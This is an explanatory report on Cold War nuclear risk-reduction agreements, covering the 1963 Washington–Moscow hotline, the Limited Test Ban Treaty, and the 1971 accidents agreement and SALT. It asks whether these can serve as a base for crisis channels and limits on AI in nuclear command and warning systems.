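# Nuclear arms-control agreements as a base for crisis hotlines and limits on AI in nuclear forces

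## Background: nuclear agreements, crisis channels and AI in nuclear forces

Nuclear arms control consists of agreements between states to limit their nuclear weapons or how they test, deploy or use them. It developed mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the two governments came close to a war that neither wanted. Besides signing treaties, they set up arrangements such as hotlines and advance notices of missile tests, which aim to prevent a war from starting by mistake but don't limit the size of arsenals.

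Much of the treaty structure no longer exists. New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work among three large nuclear powers. Armed forces are also adding artificial intelligence to the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Policymakers as well as historians therefore now have reason to ask whether one agreement between nuclear rivals helps to produce the next.

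### Treaties, risk-reduction measures and political statements

An arms-control agreement limits weapons or what states may do with them. A risk-reduction measure lowers the chance of accidental or mistaken war without limiting weapon numbers. According to Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, the two addressed different fears. Arms control was meant to steady the balance between US and Soviet forces, so that neither side would race ahead or see an advantage in a deliberate large-scale strike. Risk reduction addressed misperceptions, such as mistaking a false alarm or a test launch for an attack.

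The most relevant measures here are means of communication. A crisis channel is a standing line for urgent messages between governments or militaries. The best-known kind is a hotline, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A launch notification is advance notice to another state of a missile test. Since the late 1980s, Washington and Moscow have each run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a round-the-clock office that exchanges the messages their agreements require.

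Governments disagree about what counts as nuclear risk reduction. Opatowski (2026) sorted a decade of official proposals into eight overlapping categories in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a compendium from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Hotlines, risk reduction centres and launch notices fall under crisis prevention, AI falls under technological governance, and arms control is a category of its own. Some states see risk reduction as an interim step towards disarmament, while others, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, fear that it will become a substitute for disarmament. The Dutch institute Clingendael (2020) notes that governments can discuss risk reduction without first agreeing on whether nuclear weapons are worth having. That makes it a plausible place to start when relations are bad, but it also explains why states that want the larger question settled are suspicious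 of it.

Nuclear commitments differ in whether they are legally binding and whether they limit weapons. New START was a binding treaty that limited weapons. The 1987 agreement that created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers was also binding, but it did not limit weapons. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, leaders in Washington and Moscow announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is not legally binding and does not remove any warheads. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, find that no legal framework yet requires nuclear-armed states to maintain human control.

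The US-China channel of September 2026 is at the political end of this range. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that helps rivals communicate. She does not consider it arms control because it does not restrain either country's AI and has no enforcement or verification (checks by one party that another is keeping an agreement).

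Vague statements can be useful in bargaining. According to Sokov and colleagues, Moscow wanted agreement on general principles before it would settle practical details, while Washington cared mostly about the details. In the 1970s the United States accepted loosely worded texts on principles, which they interpret as a concession made to obtain more concrete measures. They see a similar preference for principles in Beijing today. This does not show that the concrete measures were worth the concession, and sceptics doubt the value of even binding treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), a catalogue prepared for the US Congress, records their view that such agreements do little to restrain adversaries and restrain American forces too much.

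### From warning to launch

Any limit on AI in nuclear forces would apply to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders about nuclear weapons. The American NC3 system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The designers of American NC3 follow the "always/never" rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off by accident or without that order.

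Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it in flight. To confirm an attack, US practice requires two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not enough. In a large first strike, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, officers would hold a series of conferences over secure lines, first to judge the warning data and then, if the signs of attack grow stronger, to bring in the president and the senior commanders. The time from warning to impact may be as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only a few minutes for a missile fired from a nearby submarine.

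The president alone makes the decision. He chooses from prepared strike options or ones that planners have adapted to the crisis, and proves his identity with codes on a card kept on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. At the last step, execution, crews check the order against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and on most US weapons an electronic lock, the permissive action link, prevents arming without the right code. Commanders can call back bombers, but nobody can stop a land-based missile after launch.

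Nuclear command systems differ a good deal between countries, which matters for any common rule. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, contrast the sprawling Cold War networks of the United States and Russia with China's simpler one, which has less old hardware and can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan concentrate control in fewer places, close to their capitals. In the United States, much of the network also serves conventional forces, so a rule about software in nuclear systems could also significantly affect conventional operations.

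### Where AI comes in

The United States is replacing much of its NC3 equipment, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The replacement is an obvious opportunity to add AI. Some automation is decades old. Early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), and the sensors now use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The table follows the American sequence. The entries it lists as in use cover automation in a broad sense, much of it conventional software rather than machine learning.

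| Step | Automation in use | AI under development or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Semi-automated detection and tracking of launches (Agahi) | Machine learning to discard false missile tracks and spot faulty sensors (Agahi) |
| Assessment | Software that merges sensor data and characterises the threat (Saltini and colleagues) | Faster merging of satellite, radar and intelligence data, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is pursuing (Agahi) |
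| Leader's decision | Displays of options and their consequences (Saltini and colleagues) | Models of an adversary's likely reactions (Hays); strike options that update as intelligence arrives (Saltini and colleagues) |
| Order | Pre-programmed composition of launch messages after a human decision (Saltini and colleagues) | Automatic rerouting of messages around jamming or cyberattack (Hays) |
| Execution | Automatic reports on the readiness of forces (Saltini and colleagues) | Checks on codes and on unusual activity at the final locks (Hays) |

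Most of this is decision-support software, which sorts, summarises or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. The rest moves messages or reports on equipment, and neither kind launches a weapon on its own.

An automatic launch system would fire, or release the authority to fire, without a fresh decision by the national leader. The nearest precedent is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if its operators could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer on duty, so a person still made the final decision. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation after a strike that killed the leaders. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs an equivalent.

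Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about automation as a tool of blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited conflict is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite destruction in return. The threat might be more believable if a machine would carry it out regardless. They tested this on members of the British parliament and the general public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real crisis, but these suggest that a government promising not to automate launch would give up something it might want.

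Decision support raises harder problems. Hays sees a real benefit in clearer warning data, which could give officials more time to confer before the president has to choose. He also reports the opposite concern, that automated aids at this stage could make a miscalculation more likely. Agahi argues that software may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. A president with ten minutes left and only one assessment to look at still formally makes the decision, but may have little basis for rejecting the software's recommendation. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, though they have made no formal commitment against them. Such a commitment would apply to almost nothing in the table.

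### How one agreement might lead to another

Spillover occurs when one agreement makes an agreement on another matter easier to reach. It happens by four main routes, which leave different kinds of evidence.

Sometimes the later agreement is a by-product of the same talks. Delegations negotiating missile limits may find a smaller matter they can settle sooner. American and Soviet negotiators did this in 1971, when the SALT talks on strategic arms produced an agreement on nuclear accidents.

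Governments can also reuse an office or a communication link. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the centres agreed on in 1987 became the channel for messages under various arms-control treaties.

States can copy risk-reduction measures without sharing an office, because they need only a text or practice to adapt. According to Sokov and colleagues, the US-Soviet system of risk reduction helped inspire measures between India and Pakistan.

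The last route is to extend an existing clause to a new technology. For example, the 1971 accidents agreement requires each side to report signs of interference with missile-warning systems, and the two governments could agree that this duty covers cyberattacks on those systems' software. This avoids the need for a new treaty only if both sides interpret the existing wording the same way.

Current interest in managing AI may also help reduce nuclear risk, and Perry World House proposes that nuclear risk reduction "piggyback" on it. But connecting two subjects does not always help. Under linkage, a government makes progress on one issue depend on another, so a dispute over one can block the other.

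### The common-cause objection

A simpler explanation for why agreements come in clusters is that a frightening crisis, or a thaw in relations, may make two governments willing to sign several at once. The first agreement would then have come before the second without causing it, and little would have changed if the first had never been signed.

Considerable historical evidence supports this objection. Sokov and colleagues argue that risk-reduction measures often improved the chances of arms control, but their account of the measures' origins suggests that both had a common cause. They argue that the political will to negotiate, compromise and comply came from memories of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and smaller crises, and that a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war was not enough on its own. Most of the measures date from the early 1960s to the late 1980s, when both superpowers broadly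 accepted the division of the world between them. China was not part of that understanding and did not join the agreements.

Spillover is hardest to show between agreements that came out of the same talks, since whatever brought the delegations to the table could explain everything they signed there. The evidence is firmer when a later agreement uses an earlier one's office or copies its wording, but this shows only that the later agreement drew on the earlier one, not that it needed to. Two governments that want to exchange launch notices can install a new line, which is much easier than reaching the political agreement to do so. The case for spillover is strongest where the earlier arrangement saved the governments something difficult, such as building trust in a procedure or negotiating for months, and where relations were too poor for goodwill alone to explain the result.

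Four questions help to separate the two explanations and to judge what an agreement was worth as a base for others:

- Which came first? An agreement cannot have produced another that the parties had already largely negotiated.
- What did the parties reuse? It may have been an office, a line, a text or a team of negotiators. If they reused nothing, a common cause is the better guess.
- Did anyone use the arrangement in a crisis? Sokov and colleagues see no point in building or updating tools that nobody will use under pressure.
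- Did it survive a breakdown in relations? Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) presents the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on launch notices as a model of technical risk reduction that can outlast extreme political tension, and Russia went on using its existing risk-reduction arrangements with the United States after it suspended New START. A channel that lasts in this way is still there when the next negotiation begins, although its survival does not show that it will bring one about.

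## The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and the test-ban treaty

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way of reaching each other. Their messages went through ordinary diplomatic channels, where staff had to encode, send, decode and translate each one. According to the Crypto Museum, the Americans took about 12 hours to receive and make sense of Khrushchev's 3,000-word settlement offer of 26 October 1962. Time magazine reported in spring 1963 that other exchanges had taken up to seven hours. A second, tougher letter arrived before Washington had replied to the first. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy and his advisers working from two contradictory letters and basing their decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted.

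### From proposal to agreement

The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both were interested. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wanted him to propose a telephone link at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not bring it up.

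In 1962 both governments included better communications between leaders in their draft treaties on general disarmament. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reprints a State Department history, notes that the Soviet measures were not separable from the rest of Moscow's disarmament programme, so better communications had to wait for a wider agreement. Kennedy did not seem troubled by the delay. *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev* reports that he told reporters on 23 July 1962 that the problem was "a difference of viewpoint" and not communications.

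On 12 December 1962, the United States gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a paper listing several ways to reduce the risk of accidental war, which governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted one of them, a direct line between Washington and Moscow, on 5 April 1963. Miller reports that this surprised U.S. officials, who attributed it to the Cuban missile crisis. The two delegations signed a memorandum on 20 June. The idea predated the crisis, but the crisis had made both governments willing to adopt it separately from the larger package.

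### How the link worked

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserved the hotline for emergencies. Each government had to keep its own end running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send any. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, think the lack of a fixed protocol or any duty to use the hotline probably reflected a worry that it might weaken deterrence.

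The hotline's main circuit was a telegraph cable that ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and could carry messages in both directions at once. If it failed, operators would switch to a radio circuit through Tangier. The terminals were teleprinters, which print typed text at the far end. The red telephone familiar from films never existed, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* points out.

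Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated. Washington therefore gave Moscow four sets of machines that printed English and received four sets that printed Russian, with no payment by either side.

The hotline used one-time tapes to encrypt messages, each tape carrying a random key at least as long as the message. The sending machine combined the key and the message character by character, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to recover the text. If the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused, an eavesdropper cannot break the cipher. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in Cryptologic History" Calendar* (2024), a Norwegian company made the cipher machines for both ends, and the keys were on punched paper tape. Each government prepared the tapes for its own outgoing messages and passed them to the other government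 through that government's embassy. With this system, neither had to reveal the more sensitive methods it used for its own traffic.

The first transmission, on 30 August 1963, was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the alphabet. Operators then tested the line around the clock, with the Americans sending in even hours and the Soviets in odd hours. The American tests included passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviet tests included passages from Chekhov. The tests mattered because the early line was fragile. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. Time's *Untangling the Hot Line* reports that static and bad weather also disabled the link at times, though never when either side had something urgent to send.

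The first proposals were for a telephone, but officials chose written messages because they feared that in a live conversation a leader might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too fast, and that an interpreter under pressure might make matters worse. Text gave both sides time to think about a reply. It also gave them a record of the exact words, which mattered a good deal in 1967.

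### Did the hotline help to produce the test-ban treaty?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, about six weeks after the hotline memorandum. In this first case, the agreement on a crisis channel came before the agreement that limited weapons.

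| Date | Hotline | Test ban |
|---|---|---|
| April–August 1962 | Both governments include better communications in draft disarmament treaties | The United States and Britain propose a ban that leaves out underground tests; Moscow rejects it |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | Cuban missile crisis |
| 12 December 1962 | Washington proposes the line as a separate measure | |
| 5 April 1963 | Moscow accepts | |
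| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy makes the case for the line in a speech at American University | In the same speech he announces test-ban talks in Moscow |
| 20 June 1963 | Signing of the memorandum | |
| 15–25 July 1963 | | Negotiators agree on the treaty in Moscow |
| 5 August 1963 | | Signing of the treaty |
| 30 August 1963 | The line opens | |

The hotline cannot have helped the test-ban negotiators, because it opened 25 days after the treaty was signed. Any help must have come from the experience of reaching the hotline agreement. This is plausible, because the Soviet acceptance in April showed that Moscow would settle a small matter without waiting for general disarmament, and a partial test ban required the same willingness. Miller calls the hotline the first exception to a Cold War stalemate in arms control. In the *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963),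 the administration described the line as "a first step" and hoped that "more encompassing measures will follow".

The dates are more consistent with the hotline and the treaty sharing a cause than with one leading to the other. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks ten days before the two governments signed the hotline memorandum. Much of the treaty's substance was also older than the memorandum. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the final terms closely followed a proposal that Washington and London had made in August 1962, before the missile crisis. A complete ban had failed over inspections. The Americans wanted to visit sites in the Soviet Union to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow. The negotiators removed this dispute, without any help from the hotline,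 by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's territory.

The treaty also did not reuse the hotline's negotiating arrangements. The two delegations to the Geneva committee had worked out the hotline memorandum, but Kennedy sent a senior envoy, Averell Harriman, to Moscow to finish the treaty. The quick success in Geneva may have made both leaders a little more confident about the next negotiation. But their fear during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is enough to explain why they wanted both agreements, and there is no sign that the treaty would have failed without the hotline.

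### The line in use

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. The best documented is the first, the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Moscow armed Egypt and Syria, while Washington backed Israel. Neither government had used the line during more than three weeks of rising tension before the war, though they had exchanged letters by slower means.

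On 5 June, a few hours after the fighting began, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. The State Department's *Editorial Note* identifies it as the first substantive message in the line's history. President Lyndon Johnson replied within the hour. His message was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin" because the American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts for the correct form of address and used what they were told. The Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, later told this story in an interview recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

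The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days. Thompson thought Johnson's message of 8 June was a very successful use of the line. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and US aircraft were flying towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. Johnson used the line as intended, to tell Kosygin what had happened and why the planes were in the air.

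The messages about a ceasefire went less smoothly. On 6 June Johnson asked for Soviet support for a UN resolution that combined a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. By then the Soviet ambassador at the UN had accepted a ceasefire that did not mention withdrawal, a worse result for the Arab states, and the Americans held the Soviets to it. According to Thompson, Washington would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up.

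The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria. Kosygin warned that if they did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take steps "including military", and that a clash could lead to "a grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Johnson sent a calm reply. He also approved Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's proposal to turn the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. In Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, the CIA director, Richard Helms, recalled pointing out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Johnson could therefore show firmness through the fleet's movement while keeping his written message polite.

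Tension eased later that day when Israel, which had by then taken the Golan Heights, stopped fighting. The hotline probably reduced the danger of an accidental clash over the *Liberty*, and it let Johnson tell Kosygin directly that he was working for a ceasefire. It is much harder to credit the hotline with ending the war, though Johnson told Kosygin when they met two weeks later that their exchanges had helped to calm the situation.

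Much less is known about how the hotline was used in the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The State Department history confirms that the governments used the line again but does not describe the messages, and Simon and Simon noted in 2017 that only the 1967 correspondence was readily open to scholars. Claims about what the hotline achieved in 1973 therefore have little evidence behind them. Leaders also did not always choose it for their gravest messages. The most alarming Soviet message of the war, a letter in which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev raised the possibility of acting alone, came through the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

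The governments also did not use the hotline on some occasions when it might have been useful. Taylor and Bean cite the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when warning systems reported incoming American missiles and the Soviet military did not use the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched anything.

### Threats and deception

Kosygin's warning of 10 June 1967 was one of several hostile messages sent over the hotline. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, used the hotline "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, as he put it in his memoirs. Jimmy Carter said he used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Simon and Simon find that in 1967 Soviet leaders also used the line to gain time and obscure their intentions.

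Two years before the agreement, CIA analysts warned in *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) that Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near Soviet territory, to get the flights restricted. They also thought a direct line might increase the risk of war, because leaders in a crisis often want to keep their intentions unclear, and the line would let one side demand an explanation that the other did not want to give.

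A draft of the same CIA memorandum raises the more basic objection that assurances of peace prove nothing, because a leader about to launch a surprise attack would naturally send them too. Messages sent over a hotline may therefore be least convincing when the fear of attack is greatest.

The analysts also saw a partial way round this. If a single missile or bomber escaped control, the other side would probably believe a warning, because nobody would plan to start a surprise attack with one weapon and a warning. If the United States detected ambiguous signs of an attack, they advised against simply asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking. The president could instead tell him that the United States had seen suspicious signs and was putting its bombers on alert. Khrushchev would then be less likely to mistake the alert for preparations to strike, and would know that an attack had lost its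 surprise. Neither message depends on trust, and the *Liberty* message had a similar advantage because Soviet forces watching the area could see for themselves where the aircraft went.

Miller accepts that a hotline can carry lies and threats, and that its speed can cut out officials who know more than the leader. He replies that it is a cheap insurance policy, worth having even if it often proves unnecessary or unhelpful. This argument is persuasive for crises short of nuclear war. Governments that want to threaten each other have plenty of other ways to do it, as the Sixth Fleet's change of course showed, while a government that urgently needs to explain an accident may have no other channel that is fast enough. The argument is weaker once a war has gone nuclear. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the link would not survive a large nuclear exchange, when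 the leaders would most need it to arrange a halt.

### Copies and upgrades

France set up its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain followed in 1967. The CIA analysts had expected President Charles de Gaulle to dislike the American line as a sign that Washington and Moscow were deciding matters between themselves, and he responded by getting a line of his own. Neither country had just been through its own nuclear crisis with the Soviet Union, so a recent scare does not explain the timing. These lines are better evidence of spillover than the test-ban treaty is, but the spillover was modest, since Paris and London copied a working arrangement that cost little, brought some prestige and did not require them to give up any weapons.

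The American line also lasted. Washington and Moscow added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement, and on 17 July 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and drawings as well as text. The machines were working by 1986 and replaced the teleprinters. The 1984 agreement came while arms-control talks were stalled. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983 and had refused to set a date for resuming those on long-range ones. The two governments could still agree on equipment for a line they both valued, even though their dispute over missiles remained unsettled.

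Schelling, who had helped to start the idea, was disappointed by how little had followed from it. He wrote in 1984 that he and others had seen the hotline as the first of many preparations for handling crises, but that it "certainly did not initiate a proliferation of preparatory measures". The main addition by then was the accidents agreement of 1971, which had come out of negotiations over missiles.

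## The 1971 accidents agreement and the SALT talks

Those negotiations were the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Their main task was to limit long-range nuclear missiles and the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems designed to shoot them down. A State Department note records that the two governments signed the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972. On 30 September 1971, they had signed two smaller agreements negotiated by the same delegations, one on nuclear accidents and one moving the hotline to satellites.

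### Why the delegations settled accidents first

The Soviet side raised the subject in April 1970, when its chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, called for measures against accidental and unauthorised launches. His American counterpart, Smith (1970), told President Nixon in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* that he planned to respond the following week. According to an editors' note to the letter, Semenov also wanted protection against "provocative attack by a third party", meaning an attack by another country that might draw the superpowers into war with each other. His only concrete suggestion was to limit where missile submarines could patrol.

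The Americans were wary of anything that looked like a partnership. A paper held by the National Security Archive (1973) records that Washington had Smith's reply reworded to avoid implying joint systems against accidental launch. Semenov later handed Smith a note at a concert, and Kissinger complained to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that it seemed almost to propose an alliance against countries guilty of provocation. The most obvious such country was China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on their common border in 1969.

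According to the State Department record of that conversation, from July 1970, Kissinger expected no great difficulty over the technical means of notification, but he thought the political side of the Soviet proposal was too important for the SALT delegations. Dobrynin replied that the disputed clause would not be a sticking point. The final text does not mention attacks by other countries.

In the main negotiation, Moscow wanted a separate agreement on ABM systems. Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles in the same package, because an ABM limit alone would leave American land-based missiles exposed to a growing Soviet force. The two sides also disagreed about whether to count American aircraft based within range of the Soviet Union. By late 1970, according to a paper by the National Security Council staff, the talks "were grinding to a halt". The two sides could reach an agreement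 on accidents separately because it did not limit any weapons. Neither side would be worse off if it signed and the missile talks then failed, and neither had to admit inspectors.

Both governments also wanted a result to show. At a White House meeting on 8 December 1970, officials agreed to propose a joint study of the hotline as a sideline to SALT, according to the minutes in the CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970). Kissinger said that this way "at least one thing would come out of Helsinki". In January 1971, according to another State Department record, Dobrynin suggested that he and Kissinger prepare the main agreement privately, while the delegations in Vienna concluded one on accidental war "in order to show some progress".

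Two working groups under the SALT delegations did the drafting. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), they had resolved the main issues by the summer of 1971. On 4 August the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) relayed Nixon's decision to conclude the accidents agreement "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT". He required consultation with allies and Congress before signature but chose an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's consent.

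SALT thus supplied the delegations, the meetings and much of the motive for the accidents agreement, but there is little evidence that the agreement helped the missile treaties in return. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith (1971) drafted a communiqué saying that the two small agreements would "have a positive influence on the continuing negotiations", but this was wording for the press, and he had not yet shown it to the Soviets. The main deadlock had already ended on 20 May 1971, when the governments announced that they would work on an ABM limit together with some limits on offensive missiles. Later private discussions settled how many ABM systems to allow and brought submarines into the deal, and the accidents agreement had no bearing on either question.

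### The hotline moves to satellites

At the December 1970 meeting, Kissinger said the hotline was slow, depended on third countries and had only one terminal in the United States, so losing that site would cut the connection. He thought a new dedicated satellite would be the most secure replacement, but existing commercial satellites would also make the line faster and less vulnerable.

The two governments chose existing satellite systems. Under the terms in FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, the United States provided one circuit through the international commercial network Intelsat, and the Soviet Union provided another through its Molniya II satellites. Each country built a ground station for the other's system, so messages could travel by either route. Each set up several terminals but connected only one at a time, and had to be able to switch between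 them rapidly. The one-time tapes of 1963 remained in use. The Soviet Union paid for American encoding machines, but each side otherwise covered its share of the costs.

According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the satellite circuits did not enter service until January 1978, more than six years after the signing. Operators then closed the old radio circuit and kept the telegraph cable as a backup. During the 1973 Middle East war, the hotline therefore still ran on the equipment that officials had judged inadequate in 1970.

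This is a stronger case of reuse than the test-ban treaty. The 1963 memorandum stayed in force except where the new agreement changed it, and its rules for supplying the encryption tapes carried over. But SALT was mainly a convenient occasion to improve the hotline, and the two governments valued it enough that they would probably have done so at some point without the talks.

### The accidents agreement, article by article

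The accidents agreement has nine short articles. Article 1 requires each government to maintain its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". The agreement sets no common standard, so each government decides for itself what is adequate. Neither has to describe its safeguards to the other.

Article 2 covers accidents involving nuclear weapons. A government must immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. This is practical for a weapon lost in a crash, but much less so for a land-based missile already in flight, which its owner has no means of stopping.

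Article 3 requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their supporting communications. Again, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. The government that detects the event makes that judgement, often with very little time and incomplete information.

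Article 4 requires each party to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory toward the other party. It does not specify how far in advance the notice must come or what details it must include. It also does not cover launches that stay within national territory or head elsewhere, a gap that the 1988 launch-notification agreement narrowed.

For other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. Either government may also offer or request information if it thinks this would help avert war, but the other does not have to answer.

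Article 6 makes the hotline the primary channel for urgent messages and lets the governments choose any channel, including ordinary diplomacy, for other messages. This gave the hotline specific subjects for the first time. The remaining articles provide for consultations and possible amendments, and state that the agreement has unlimited duration and enters into force on signature.

The agreement has no inspections or penalties. A government could complain about an unreported incident, but it would often have no way to learn of one.

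### What the text would cover if AI failed

The agreement's duties depend on what has happened, whatever the cause, so they can apply to an incident caused by a machine-learning fault as well as one caused by a broken switch. The negotiators were not thinking about AI in 1971. The table applies the agreement's text to six hypothetical cases.

| Event | Closest article | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
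| An intruder feeds false data to missile-warning software | 3 | Yes, if it could create a risk of nuclear war |
| Software transmits a launch order that nobody approved | 2 | Yes, if a detonation is possible and could create a risk of nuclear war |
| Warning software mistakes reflected sunlight for missiles | 3 or 5 | Unclear |
| Someone tampers with the training data of a warning system not yet in service | 3 | Unclear |
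| A decision-support tool wrongly advises a leader that an attack is coming | 5 | No, though the government may choose to share information |
| A government adds AI to its warning or launch systems | None | No |

Deliberate intrusion is the easiest case to fit under Article 3, because "interference" is broad enough to include a cyberattack and the clause also covers related communications. But a government would have to report the intrusion to the country it might most suspect of carrying it out, and the report could reveal that the system was vulnerable or that the victim had detected the intruder. Article 3 requires governments to report interference but does not forbid them to cause it. The ABM Treaty prohibited interference with the satellites and other technical means that each side used to verify compliance, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

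Article 3 covers false alarms without an intruder less clearly. In November 1979 a training program on an American warning computer produced a false picture of a large Soviet attack. This was not interference in the ordinary sense, and there were no objects to identify. In the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the satellite system wrongly identified what it detected as missiles. A modern classifier could make this problem worse if it assigns a confident label to everything it detects, because a literal reader of Article 3 may then find nothing "unidentified" to report. The purpose of the article supports a wider reading, but two governments in a crisis might not agree on it.

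The larger omission is mistaken decisions by people with authority. Articles 1 and 2 are mainly about loss of control over weapons. If a president orders a strike because software has led him to believe wrongly that missiles are on their way, the order is deliberate and authorised. The same might be true if a government had formally given launch authority to an automatic system, although a launch based on a false alarm could still count as accidental. The agreement would therefore do little about misleading output from decision-support software.

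SALT negotiators did discuss the related danger of launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any incoming warhead has landed. The National Security Archive paper shows that in May 1970 American officials wanted to restate that it was desirable for neither side to feel compelled to rely on this practice. The accidents agreement does not restrict it. Launch on warning was part of the strategic balance that the main negotiations were struggling with, and a clause on it would have brought the same dispute into the accidents talks.

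An agreed interpretation of Article 3 could perhaps cover software false alarms as well as cyberattacks. A rule about what AI may recommend to a leader, or how long the leader must have to question the recommendation, would need new text.

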